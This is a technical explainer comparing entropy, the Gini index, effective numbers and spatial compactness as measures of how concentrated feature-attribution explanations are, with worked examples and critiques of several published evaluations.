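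Xplique's *Complexity*, a documentation page for an explanation software library, gives the formula and states that lower scores are better. It also notes that the calculation needs only the explanation, not the model. As a result, entropy takes little compute to calculate, but a program that returned (1, 0, 0, 0) for every prediction of every model would get a perfect score.

### Choices that change the result

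Papers that report an "entropy" of attribution scores often differ in how they turn the scores into shares. The effective numbers below come from the same three vectors.

| How the shares are calculated | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 1.89 | 1.89 | 4 |
| Squared scores | 1.17 | 1.17 | 4 |
| Absolute scores, two largest only | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2 |
| Softmax of the scores | 1.02 | 3.76 | 4 |

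**Squared scores.** Dixit and colleagues square each neuron's contribution and divide by the sum of the squares. For A, the squares are 64, 1, 1 and 0, so the first share rises from 0.8 to 0.97. The entropy falls from 0.639 to 0.157 and the normalised entropy from 0.461 to 0.113. They square the contributions to stop positive and negative ones from cancelling, but absolute values would also do this, without giving extra weight to the largest contributions. The squared version is still independent of scale, since multiplying every contribution by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by a hundred.

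Neither choice is wrong, but their results aren't comparable. Two papers could report normalised entropies of 0.46 and 0.11 for identical attribution vectors.

Some researchers set negative scores to zero instead of taking their absolute values. For the scores (5, −5), the effective number is 2 with absolute values and 1 with negative scores set to zero. The first measures how many inputs had influence in either direction, and the second measures how many supported the output. If all the scores are negative, the second method sets every score to zero, so the shares can't be calculated.

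Some other measures of concentration also use totals of only the positive values. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) study features, which are components of a language model's internal activity that a separate network extracts. Each feature has a score for every token in the vocabulary, showing how strongly it promotes that token as the next output. One of their measures divides the sum of the k highest scores by the sum of all positive scores, so the total excludes tokens that the feature suppresses.

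The formula in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* divides each layer's value by the sum of the values across layers, without taking absolute values. This works as long as no value is negative. With values of 3 and −1, the shares would be 1.5 and −0.5, and the logarithm of −0.5 is not a real number.

Scores can also cancel before the shares are calculated. Xplique first averages each pixel's scores across the colour channels, so a pixel that scores 3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue averages 0 and gets no share.

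Computers can't evaluate ln 0, so some programs add a very small positive constant δ inside the logarithm and calculate −Σ p_i ln(p_i + δ). *TriGuard* uses this form, and *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving* uses it with δ = 10⁻¹².

A constant that small has almost no effect, but a larger one can matter when there are many inputs. If 50,176 pixels have equal influence, each has a share of about 0.00002. With δ = 0.00001, the effective number would be about 33,400 instead of 50,176. Defining 0 ln 0 as 0 avoids this problem.

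*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving* also adds the constant to the denominator of the shares to prevent division by zero. When every score is zero, all the shares are 0, the entropy is 0 and the effective number is 1. A moment when no input has any influence would therefore look the same as one when a single input has all of it. Reporting L1 next to the entropy distinguishes the two.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calculates entropy from only the k highest scores. It compares explanations based on single tokens with explanations based on interactions between tokens or between longer spans. These types produce different numbers of scores for the same text, so using the same k for each makes the comparison fairer.

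The measure then describes only how evenly the total of the top scores is divided among them. With k = 2, the shares for A are 8/9 and 1/9, and the effective number falls to 1.42. For C, the effective number is 2, the maximum for two scores, although four inputs had equal influence.

**Softmax.** This function turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 by taking exponentials before dividing:

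p_i = exp(a_i / τ) / (exp(a_1 / τ) + ... + exp(a_d / τ))

The temperature τ controls how even the shares are. With τ = 1, A has shares of about 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0003, and an entropy of 0.018 nats. B has shares of 0.41, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.18, and an entropy of 1.325 nats, close to the maximum of 1.386. A now appears to have one influential input and B nearly four, although their scores are in the same proportions.

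Softmax thus makes entropy depend on magnitude, which it otherwise would not. The shares depend on the differences between scores, not on their ratios. In A, the first two scores differ by 7, so the first share is e⁷, or about 1,100, times the second. In B, they differ by 0.7, so the first share is only about twice the second. If all the scores are close to zero, the shares are nearly equal, whatever the ratios between the scores.

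The temperature sets the unit for the scores. A has the same shares with τ = 10 as B has with τ = 1. If one model's logits make its scores ten times as large as another's, a fixed temperature would make its explanations look more concentrated because of that difference in scale alone.

Adding a constant to every score, by contrast, leaves the softmax shares unchanged but changes the shares from ordinary division. Adding 1 to every score in A gives (9, 2, 2, 1) and raises the effective number under ordinary division from 1.89 to 2.80. An attribution score of zero means no influence, and ordinary division gives that input a share of zero. Softmax gives the last input in B a share of 0.18 although its score is zero. It also gives the smallest shares to strongly negative scores, so the second input in (5, −5) gets a share of only 0.00005, though it has as much influence as the first.

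Liu and Deng apply softmax, with a default temperature of 1, to each feature's scores for output tokens. They calculate entropy over the top 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens and over the whole vocabulary. They normalised the features before plotting the distribution of top-100 entropy. Without normalisation, most values were close to the maximum, with extreme outliers, as we would expect if most raw scores differ little and a few features have much larger ones.

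Softmax makes sense if the scores are logits, because a model uses the same function to turn logits into probabilities. Dividing absolute scores by their sum is better for measuring how inputs share influence separately from how much influence they have.

### Other entropies with similar names

The entropy of a classifier's output measures how uncertain its prediction is. It uses the same formula as attribution entropy, but the probabilities belong to the possible labels instead of the inputs. Either entropy can change while the other stays the same.

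Suppose a two-label classifier has a baseline logit of 0. It adds up its attribution scores to get a logit, then converts the logit into a probability with the logistic function.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Probability of the first label | 0.99995 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Output entropy (nats) | 0.0005 | 0.582 | 0.0005 |
| Attribution entropy (nats) | 0.639 | 0.639 | 1.386 |

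A and C give equally confident predictions, but in A most of the influence comes from one input and in C it comes equally from four. A confident prediction therefore doesn't imply a concentrated explanation. A and B have the same attribution entropy, but the prediction for B is much less certain.

Both kinds of entropy can also appear in the same calculation. Someone might use an attribution method to explain the entropy of a model's output, finding which inputs made the model uncertain, and then compute the entropy of those attributions to measure how widely that influence is spread across the inputs.

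A language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The entropy of these probabilities is the entropy of the next token given its context. It may be close to zero after "The capital of France is" and higher after "My favourite colour is", where many continuations are reasonable. Neither value measures how many words of the prompt influenced the model. Surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If p is 0.5, the surprisal is 0.693 nats. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could follow, weighted by their probabilities.

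Liu and Deng also compute entropy over output tokens, but theirs measures whether one internal feature promotes a few tokens or many, rather than how certain the whole model is about the next token. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) includes attention entropy among its measures of complexity. Attention entropy measures how evenly a model's attention weights are distributed, and these weights are internal quantities, not attribution scores.

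Entropy can also be part of an attribution method. Myana and colleagues' version of Integrated Gradients divides each change in the output along the path among the inputs, using weights that add up to 1. At each point, it chooses the weights with the highest entropy that keep the weighted average of the squared gradients above a threshold. These weights are a softmax of the squared gradients, with a temperature that the researchers set to 3 in most of their experiments.

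Although the method maximises the entropy of the weights, its finished heatmaps had the lowest normalised entropy of the six methods on all six classifiers. On parts of the path where the output changes rapidly, the condition on the gradients allows the weights to concentrate on a few inputs. Where the output is nearly flat, the weights are close to uniform, but these parts add little to the final scores because there is little change to divide among the inputs.

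## Gini index, effective numbers and top shares, and where they disagree with entropy

Entropy is one of several ways to measure how concentrated influence is. The alternatives start from the same shares but give different weight to large and small ones, so they can rank two attribution vectors in opposite orders. Two more invented vectors with four inputs show how this happens:

- D = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10)
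- E = (0.50, 0.45, 0.05, 0)

The scores in each vector add up to 1, so they are also the shares. In D, one input stands out and the other three have a little influence each. In E, two inputs have almost all the influence. E has the lower entropy, at 0.856 nats against 0.940 for D, but D has the larger top share.

### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally people share wealth. For attributions, the inputs take the place of people and their absolute scores take the place of wealth. To calculate the index, we sort the shares so that p_(1) is the smallest and p_(d) the largest. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give the formula

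G = 1 − 2 × Σ p_(k) × (d − k + ½) / d

where the sum runs over k from 1 to d. For A = (8, 1, 1, 0), the sorted shares are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the multipliers are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The products add up to 0.2, so G = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. For C, where all four shares are equal, G = 0.

You can also get the same number by adding up the differences between every pair of shares and dividing by d. In A, the six differences are 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to 2.4, and 2.4 / 4 is again 0.6.

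With d inputs, the largest possible Gini index G is 1 − 1/d, which occurs when one input has all the influence. The index can't exceed 0.75 with four inputs, but it can come very close to 1 with 50,176 pixels. If k inputs have equal influence and the rest have none, G = 1 − k/d.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies the Gini index to absolute attribution scores, calls the result "sparseness", and uses it to compare the explanations of models trained in different ways. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, offers the same calculation and treats higher values as better. Greater concentration raises the Gini index but lowers entropy, so a table with both measures needs to state how to read each one.

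According to the Quantus documentation, the test requires that inputs that truly predict the output have significant scores and that irrelevant inputs have negligible ones. The Gini index measures only part of this because, like entropy, it depends only on the scores and can't show whether the large ones belong to the predictive inputs.

Readers may also confuse the Gini index with "Gini impurity", which in machine learning usually means 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. A higher Gini index means more concentration, while a higher Gini impurity means less. The two can still have similar values. D, for example, has a Gini index of 0.45 and a Gini impurity of 0.48.

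### Top-k share and effective complexity

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. It is the easiest of these measures to explain, because it answers a direct question: how much of the total influence would someone see by looking at only k inputs? The answer for D and E depends on k:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

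D is more concentrated than E by top-1 share but less concentrated by top-2 or top-3 share. A single top-k share also does not depend on how influence is divided within the top k or among the rest. The top-2 share is 0.95 both for E and for (0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0), in which one input has nearly all the influence.

Nguyen and Martínez proposed a related measure, effective complexity, that also requires running the model. It keeps the k highest-scoring inputs fixed, varies the others, and measures the expected loss, or how far the output moves from the original. The effective complexity is the smallest k that keeps this loss below a chosen tolerance.

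Suppose a model adds up its inputs, and removing an input lowers the output by exactly that input's share. If we tolerate a 15% loss, we need to keep three inputs for D but only two for E. If we tolerate 35%, we need only one for D but still two for E. The ranking therefore depends on the tolerance, just as it depends on k.

Effective complexity is harder to satisfy with an arbitrary explanation because the measure uses the model. A program that always returned (1, 0, 0, 0) would have a low effective complexity only if keeping the first input preserved the output.

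### A family of effective numbers

The sum of the squared shares has a simple interpretation. If we draw two inputs at random, each time with probabilities equal to the shares, it is the probability of drawing the same input twice. With k equally influential inputs this probability is 1/k, so its inverse is another effective number of inputs:

N₂ = 1 / (p_1² + ... + p_d²)

For D, the squares add up to 0.52 and N₂ = 1.92. For E, they add up to 0.455 and N₂ = 2.20. D is more concentrated by this measure. N₂ also equals (L1 / L2)², which separates the two properties that L2 mixes. For C, this gives (10 / 5)² = 4.

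Both N₂ and exp(H) belong to a family called the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species in a way that takes account of how common each one is. The Hill number of order q is

N_q = (p_1^q + ... + p_d^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where the sum includes only non-zero shares. If k inputs have shares of 1/k, the sum is k × k^(−q) = k^(1 − q), so N_q = k for every order. When the shares are unequal, a higher order gives more weight to the largest shares and a smaller effective number.

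The formula is undefined at q = 1 because the exponent divides by zero, but it has a limit there. The logarithm of N_q is ln(Σ p_i^q) / (1 − q), whose numerator and denominator both approach 0 as q approaches 1. The ratio of their derivatives at q = 1 is −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is H, so the Hill number of order 1 is exp(H).

| Order | Equivalent measure | A | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of non-zero scores | 3 | 4 | 3 |
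| 1 | exp(H) | 1.89 | 2.56 | 2.35 |
| 2 | Inverse sum of squares | 1.52 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Infinity | 1 / largest share | 1.25 | 1.43 | 2 |

E is more concentrated than D at orders 0 and 1 but less concentrated at order 2 and above. The ranking changes at an order of about 1.3.

Order 0 is rarely useful for attributions because a score of 0.000001 counts as much as a score of 8. Hurley and Rickard consider a count of non-zero values completely inappropriate when the data are noisy.

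### Why the measures disagree about D and E

Entropy gives small shares considerable weight. The three small inputs in D have 30% of the influence but contribute 0.691 of its 0.940 nats, or 73% of the entropy. The two smallest inputs in E have 5% of the influence and contribute 0.150 nats, or 18%. D has the higher entropy mainly because this 30% is spread over three inputs.

Because the shares are squared, small ones add very little to the sum. In D, the three small inputs contribute only 0.03 of 0.52, so N₂ depends almost entirely on the input with a share of 0.70. In E, the two largest shares contribute 0.25 and 0.2025, which together are less than the 0.49 from the largest share in D. The top share includes only the largest input's share and leaves out all the others.

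The Gini index depends on ranks as well as shares. It equals twice the average of the top-k shares over all k from 1 to d, minus (1 + 1/d). For D, the average is 0.85, so G = 1.70 − 1.25 = 0.45. For E, the average is 0.8625, so G = 1.725 − 1.25 = 0.475. D's top-k share is 0.20 higher at k = 1, but E's is 0.15 higher at k = 2 and 0.10 higher at k = 3, so E has a slightly higher Gini index.

This also lets us check quickly whether a comparison depends on the measure. If one vector's top-k share is at least as large as another's for every k, we can turn the second vector into the first by moving influence from less influential inputs to more influential ones. None of the measures above can then rank the two vectors in the opposite order. A has top-k shares of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which are all larger than D's, so A is more concentrated than D by every measure here. If neither vector is ahead for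 every k, the measures may or may not agree. For example, E has a larger top-2 share than A (0.95 compared with 0.90), but A is more concentrated by entropy, the Gini index and N₂.

The differences can be much larger with many inputs. Suppose one word in a text of 1,000 words has half the influence and the other 999 share the rest equally. The effective number is 63 by entropy but only 4.0 by the inverse sum of squares. We can't tell from either number whether the small scores are real or noise from the attribution method. If they are real, a reader who sees only four words misses nearly half the influence, but if they are noise, the effective number of 63 mostly reflects noise.

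### Six criteria for measures of concentration

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity, their word for concentration, using six criteria. The first four come from work by the economist Hugh Dalton on unequal incomes, and their names keep the comparison with wealth:

- **Robin Hood:** moving influence from a larger input to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers concentration.
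- **Scaling:** multiplying every score by the same positive number changes nothing.
- **Rising Tide:** adding the same positive amount to every absolute score lowers concentration, unless the scores were already equal.
- **Cloning:** combining the vector with an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** once one input is large enough, making it larger always raises concentration.
- **Babies:** adding an input with a score of zero raises concentration.

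We can change A in each of these ways to test four measures: the Gini index, the Theil index ln d − H, the entropy H, and H / ln d. The Theil index, like the Gini index, is a measure of inequality from economics. Both indices rise with concentration, while H and H / ln d fall.

| Change to A | New vector | Gini | H | H / ln d | ln d − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 1, 1, 0) | 0.600 | 0.639 | 0.461 | 0.747 |
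| Robin Hood | (7, 2, 1, 0) | 0.550 | 0.802 | 0.578 | 0.584 |
| Scaling | (80, 10, 10, 0) | 0.600 | 0.639 | 0.461 | 0.747 |
| Rising Tide | (9, 2, 2, 1) | 0.429 | 1.029 | 0.742 | 0.358 |
| Cloning | (8, 1, 1, 0, 8, 1, 1, 0) | 0.600 | 1.332 | 0.641 | 0.747 |
| Bill Gates | (80, 1, 1, 0) | 0.732 | 0.132 | 0.095 | 1.255 |
| Babies | (8, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.680 | 0.639 | 0.397 | 0.970 |

One example can show that a measure fails a criterion, but not that it always passes. Hurley and Rickard prove that the Gini index meets all six criteria. For the entropy measures, the results in the table also hold in general, with one exception described below.

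**Entropy** fails Cloning because copying the vector halves every share and doubles the number of terms, which adds ln 2 to H. It fails Babies because adding a zero leaves H unchanged. Both failures make sense if we want to count the inputs that have influence. Two copies of A contain twice as many influential inputs, so exp(H) should double from 1.89 to 3.79, and an input with no influence shouldn't change the count.

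**Normalised entropy** passes Babies, because adding a zero increases ln d but not H. The exception is a vector in which one input has all the influence, since its normalised entropy is already 0 and can't fall further. It fails Cloning because duplicating every input adds ln 2 to both the numerator and the denominator:

(H + ln 2) / (ln d + ln 2)

Replacing each entry of a vector with the same number of identical copies raises its normalised entropy, H / ln d, unless all the shares were already equal. As the number of copies grows, the normalised entropy approaches 1, whatever the original vector was. For example, if we draw A as a four-pixel picture and replace each pixel with four identical ones, the picture looks the same, but its normalised entropy rises from 0.461 to 0.730. The Gini index stays at 0.6.

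**The Theil index** passes all six. Copying the vector adds ln 2 to both ln d and H, so the index, ln d − H, doesn't change. Taking exp(−(ln d − H)) gives exp(H) / d, which is the effective number divided by the number of inputs. For A, this is 1.89 / 4 = 0.47. Unlike the Gini index, the Theil index has no fixed upper limit, since its maximum is ln d.

Hurley and Rickard also prove that some criteria follow from others. A measure that passes Robin Hood and Scaling must pass Bill Gates. Taking the same fraction of influence from every other input and giving it to the largest reverses Robin Hood, so it raises concentration. Multiplying all the scores by whatever number restores the others to their original sizes then leaves concentration unchanged, by Scaling. Together, the two steps increase only the largest score, so that increase must raise concentration, as Bill Gates requires. If the measure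 also passes Cloning, it must pass Babies.

The paper recommends the Gini index because it was the only one of the fifteen measures to meet all six criteria. The Theil index was not among the fifteen. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) reports that the PQ Index also meets all six.

The six criteria also don't always determine which of two vectors is more concentrated. The Gini and Theil indices both meet all six, but they rank D and (0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05) in opposite orders. The new vector has the higher Gini index, 0.475 against 0.450, but the lower Theil index, 0.419 against 0.446.

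Shannon entropy fails every criterion in Hurley and Rickard's reported results, but this doesn't apply to attribution entropy. Their version uses squared values, and the printed formula increases as the values become more even, although the paper expects measures to increase with sparsity. The reported failure on Scaling also conflicts with the formula, which gives the same result for (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 6, 10).

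Cloning is the most debatable criterion, and Hurley and Rickard accept that it is arguable for some applications. They defend it by arguing that a measure should converge as we draw more values from the same distribution. When they drew increasingly large sets from a Poisson distribution, only three of the fifteen measures converged, including the Gini index. The Hoyer measure, which rescales L1 / L2 to lie between 0 and 1, fails only Cloning, and they note that it does as well as the Gini index when the number of inputs is fixed.

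The Babies property, that adding zeros raises the Gini index, also matters in practice. Chalasani and colleagues used a dataset that describes mushrooms by 22 categories, encoded as 120 yes-or-no columns, of which only 22 are non-zero for any one mushroom. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the other 98 columns a score of zero, so the Gini index would be 1 − 22/120 = 0.82 even if all 22 categories had equal influence. Similarly, most pixels in their pictures of handwritten digits are black. They therefore compared the Gini index between models on the same data instead of interpreting its absolute value.

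### A comparison on image classifiers

Myana and colleagues also used the Gini index to compare six attribution methods on six image classifiers. Their own method, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), had the lowest normalised entropy on all six classifiers. But by the Gini index, the most concentrated method on five of them was Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which divides each change in output along the path in proportion to the squared gradients. On the sixth, MobileNetV4, it was Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG).

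| Classifier | Entropy, ERIG | Entropy, IDGI | Gini, ERIG | Gini, IDGI | Gini, Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.747 | 0.835 | 0.804 |
| EfficientNet | 0.896 | 0.921 | 0.732 | 0.812 | 0.798 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.896 | 0.939 | 0.713 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| ViT-Base | 0.823 | 0.921 | 0.841 | 0.930 | 0.819 |
| EVA-02 | 0.864 | 0.940 | 0.798 | 0.886 | 0.792 |
| DeiT3 | 0.852 | 0.918 | 0.818 | 0.913 | 0.827 |

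Guided IG had the highest normalised entropy of the six methods, about 0.998 on every classifier, which made it the most dispersed by that measure. By the Gini index, however, it was among the three most concentrated.

Myana and colleagues explain the disagreement by how the heatmaps look. IDGI puts much of its total score on a few isolated pixels with extremely large values, which raises the Gini index, but the pixels around them still vary a lot. ERIG has no such extreme pixels and a less noisy background, which lowers the entropy and makes the heatmap easier to compress.

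This may be part of the reason, but the two measures were also calculated from different numbers. The entropy values come from the 8-bit pictures mentioned earlier, while the researchers calculated the Gini index from a separate version of each heatmap prepared for display. Guided IG's normalised entropy of 0.998 and Gini index of 0.80 can't describe the same vector. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that entropy means the effective number is about 98% of the pixels. With that Gini index, it can be at most about 27%, which occurs when the shares grow exponentially with rank.

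IDGI has the same problem. On ResNet101, a Gini index of 0.835 would limit its normalised entropy to about 0.86 at that picture size, but the reported value is 0.891. The disagreement between ERIG and IDGI could therefore come partly or entirely from how the researchers prepared the heatmaps, and the published values don't show how much would remain if the Gini index and entropy were calculated from the same scores.

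The choice of measure also matters for Myana and colleagues' conclusions about their own method, ERIG, which ranks first by entropy but only second or third by the Gini index. They describe concentration as a possible by-product of removing noise, not as proof of quality, and point out that a heatmap can be equally concentrated on the object or on a few noisy pixels.

To distinguish these cases, they measured how well each heatmap overlapped the labelled object. IDGI had the least overlap on every classifier, and ERIG had the most. On ResNet101, IDGI scored 0.021 and ERIG scored 0.162. This test penalizes heatmaps with a few extreme values, because the researchers scaled each map to between 0 and 1 and counted only pixels above a series of thresholds, starting at 0.05. If one pixel's value is 100 times as large as the others, the others all fall below the lowest threshold, even if they cover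 the object exactly.

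## Position, grouping and averaging, which a single entropy value hides

Shuffling the pixels of a heatmap doesn't change its entropy, Gini index or top-k share, so a bright patch over a dog's face scores the same as those pixels scattered across the photograph. Entropy does depend on how finely we divide the input. For a whole dataset, it also depends on whether we average the shares and then calculate entropy, or calculate entropy for each input and then average the results.

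### Where the influential pixels are

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a measure that does depend on position, called Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every score and keep the highest-scoring 20% of pixels.
2. Connect each of these pixels to its 500 nearest neighbours among them, and record the distances.
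3. Find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of connections with the smallest total length that still joins all the pixels. Divide the number of pixels by this length.
4. Find the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the pixels. Divide 1 by the square root of its area.
5. Multiply the two results together, and then by the diagonal of the picture.

This gives

compactness = (number of pixels / tree length) × (1 / √hull area) × diagonal

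Suppose a picture of 10 by 10 pixels has nine pixels with equal scores and 91 with scores of zero, and we keep only the nine. However we arrange them, the effective number is 9 and the Gini index is 0.91, but the compactness changes:

| Arrangement of the nine pixels | Tree length | Hull area | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solid 3 by 3 block | 8 | 4 | 7.95 |
| Small clusters at the corners of a square | 24 | 64 | 0.66 |
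| An even grid, four pixels apart | 32 | 64 | 0.50 |

The block scores 16 times as high as the grid because its tree is a quarter as long and its hull is a quarter as wide. The corner clusters score only a third higher than the grid because their hull includes the empty space between them. A heatmap that sharply outlines two objects on opposite sides of a photograph would therefore get a low score.

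Mesgari and colleagues calculated compactness for 250 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with 20 kinds of object. They used two networks trained with labels, ResNet34 and VGG-16, and one trained without them, SimCLR. The methods included Grad-CAM, which scores the cells of a coarse grid inside the network and enlarges the result to the size of the picture, and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The average scores were:

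| Method | ResNet34 | VGG-16 | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265 | 198 | not tested |
| Relevance propagation, flat first layer | 145 | 140 | 136 |
| Relevance propagation, γ and z^B rules | 131 | 135 | 130 |
| Relevance propagation, ε rule | 131 | 119 | 120 |
| SHAP (gradient approximation) | 116 | 118 | 122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 116 | 118 | 119 |

These values are about 100 times what the formula gives, so the researchers appear to have rescaled them.

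Grad-CAM scores highest because its grid, typically only 7 by 7, becomes smooth blobs when enlarged. The top pixels for Integrated Gradients reached almost to the edges of the picture. A high score can also be an artefact. Mesgari and colleagues attribute the ε rule's relatively high score on ResNet34 to the network's shortcut connections, which reduce the resolution and so break the heatmap into isolated clusters.

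Compactness generally rose with the Gini index, with a correlation of up to 0.85, and fell with entropy and effective complexity. To show that compactness adds something to these measures, Mesgari and colleagues present pairs of heatmaps that score similarly on one of them but differ in compactness. The pair that differed most in compactness scored 160.58 and 124.94, with effective complexities of 50,172 and 50,176. But the images have 50,176 pixels, so effective complexity was at or just below its maximum for both heatmaps and could hardly have distinguished them.

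Compactness did not correlate consistently with scores on a faithfulness test that removes pixels, or on a localisation test that checks whether the highest-scoring pixels lie on the labelled object. Mesgari and colleagues conclude that a compact heatmap can be unfaithful or highlight the wrong region.

They present compactness as a measure of which heatmaps people find legible, but they didn't run a user study. Their evidence is other measures and their own inspection of example heatmaps, and their judgments didn't always match the scores. When they made one method's heatmaps progressively coarser, compactness peaked at 308 with ten flattened layers, but they judged the heatmap with about one flattened layer best. They acknowledge that the measure seems biased towards blobs.

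Varying the number of pixels kept also changed the scores, especially for Grad-CAM, but had little effect on the ranking of methods. The measure counts every kept pixel equally, so it ignores differences in attribution size among them.

When a prediction concerns one place in the input, we can measure distance from that place without choosing a threshold. *DocXEval* does this for models that label individual words in receipts and forms. It sets negative scores to zero, converts the rest to shares, and calculates

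S = √(Σ p_i × (distance of input i from the labelled word)²)

Suppose the first input in A = (8, 1, 1, 0) is the labelled word itself. If the next two inputs are 10 units away, the spread S is 4.5, and if they are 100 units away, it is 45. The entropy is 0.639 in both cases. On all four datasets, Integrated Gradients had a considerably larger spread than occlusion or attention weights.

### When the evidence covers most of the picture

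Expecting a compact heatmap is reasonable when a small object determines the label, but satellite pictures often have labels such as "forest" that apply to nearly every pixel. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* that entropy and the Gini index penalise good explanations of such pictures.

Klotz and colleagues give the example of a picture almost entirely covered by forest. Occlusion produces a heatmap that highlights the forest evenly and has a Gini index of 0.08. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces one that highlights a small area and has a Gini index of 0.47, which is better if we assume concentrated explanations are simpler. They consider the first heatmap easy to interpret and the second misleading.

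If the model relies equally on every pixel of a class, a perfectly faithful heatmap has a Gini index of 1 minus the fraction of the picture that the class covers. The index is 0.10 for a forest covering 90% of the picture and 0.95 for a lake covering 5%. Klotz and colleagues suggest adjusting the measures for the size of the class. A simple way would be to divide the effective number by the number of pixels in the class, which gives 1 for both the forest and the lake. This requires a map of which pixels belong to the class, which is expensive to make.

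But the forest example doesn't establish which heatmap is more faithful. Klotz and colleagues hid 50-by-50-pixel squares in 120-by-120-pixel pictures and scored each pixel by averaging over all the squares that covered it, which smooths the heatmap whatever the model relies on. Hiding part of a large, repetitive area may also have little effect. In another picture, covering part of a field with black raised the model's certainty of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. Klotz and colleagues note that a small region can be enough to identify a class that covers most of a picture, in which case the concentrated heatmap might be the faithful one.

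Klotz and colleagues also tested ten evaluation measures with MetaQuantus, which adds noise to the picture or the model. A reliable measure should stay about the same when the noise is too weak to change the predicted label, and should respond when the noise is strong enough to change it. Entropy scored 0.63 and the Gini index 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three datasets. The best measure, which tests how stable explanations are under small changes to the picture, scored 0.79. Both entropy and the Gini index responded poorly to strong noise, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to classes that cover large areas. They caution that reliability in this sense doesn't prove a measure is valid.

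The area of a class also affects magnitude measures. In a picture with both agricultural and urban land, the model gave the two labels similar outputs, so relevance propagation distributed a similar total for each. The agricultural land was larger, and its pixels scored up to 0.02, while the urban pixels scored up to 0.18. By maximum score, the urban pixels seem nine times as important, although the totals are similar.

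### Pixels or patches, tokens or words

Entropy also changes when we divide the same input into smaller or larger units. To find out by how much, we can put the inputs into groups. Let P_g be the total share of group g, and let q_i = p_i / P_g be the share of input i within its group. Then p_i = P_g × q_i, so ln p_i = ln P_g + ln q_i. Substituting this into the formula for entropy gives

H = −Σ P_g ln P_g + Σ P_g H_g

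where both sums run over the groups and H_g = −Σ q_i ln q_i is the entropy within group g. The first part is the entropy between groups, and the second is the average entropy within them, weighted by their shares.

Suppose the first input in A is a word that a language model reads as four subword tokens, with its score divided equally among them. The entropy between words is still 0.639. The entropy within this word is ln 4 = 1.386, and the word's share of the total score is 0.8, so the split adds 0.8 × 1.386 = 1.109 and raises the total entropy to 1.748.

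| | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | (8, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0) |
| Entropy H | 0.639 | 1.748 |
| Effective number | 1.89 | 5.74 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.461 | 0.898 |
| Gini index | 0.600 | 0.257 |
| Largest share | 0.8 | 0.2 |

By every measure in the table, influence looks much more dispersed over tokens than over words, although the model and the text are the same. Normalising doesn't remove this difference, so an effective number needs a unit, such as "1.89 words" or "5.74 tokens".

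The same applies to images. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16. If one patch has all the influence, spread equally over its pixels, the normalised entropy is 0 over patches but 0.51 over pixels.

This makes it hard to compare a method that scores whole patches with one that scores pixels, so *DocXEval* first converts every explanation to the same groups, which are words for text and patches for the page image. It then adds up the signed scores in each group. To keep large groups from seeming important only because they contain many inputs, it multiplies each group's total by the size of the smallest group divided by the size of that group. For example, if the smallest group is a single token, the total for a four-token word is divided by four.

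With this scaling, the entropy describes the words' average influence per token instead of how they share the total influence. In the example above, the four-token word's score falls from 8 to 2, so the word scores become (2, 1, 1, 0) and the effective number rises from 1.89 to 2.83. The scaled scores no longer add up to the change in output, so *DocXEval* uses the original scores to test completeness.

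Grouping absolute scores can't raise entropy, because the within-group part of the formula above is never negative. Adding up signed scores before taking absolute values can raise it. For example, if one word has two tokens with scores of 100 and −100, and four other words have one token each with a score of 1, the two large scores cancel and entropy rises from about 1.16 bits to 2 bits.

| How we group the scores | Effective number |
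|---|---|
| No grouping | 2.23 tokens |
| Add absolute scores within each word | 1.13 words |
| Add signed scores within each word | 4 words |

In the last row, the two large scores cancel, so the word that contains them seems to have no influence. In *DocXEval*, Integrated Gradients gave some words positive scores for their text and negative scores for their position on the page, and these also largely cancelled when added.

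Input groups can themselves be grouped by type. For each document, *DocXEval* takes the top 10% of input groups and calculates what fraction comes from the text, the layout and the image. On one collection of scanned documents, attention weights suggested that the model relied mainly on the image, which supplied up to 80% of the top groups, while Integrated Gradients suggested that it relied mainly on the text. These fractions also depend on how many groups each type has, because a page with 20 words still has 196 image patches.

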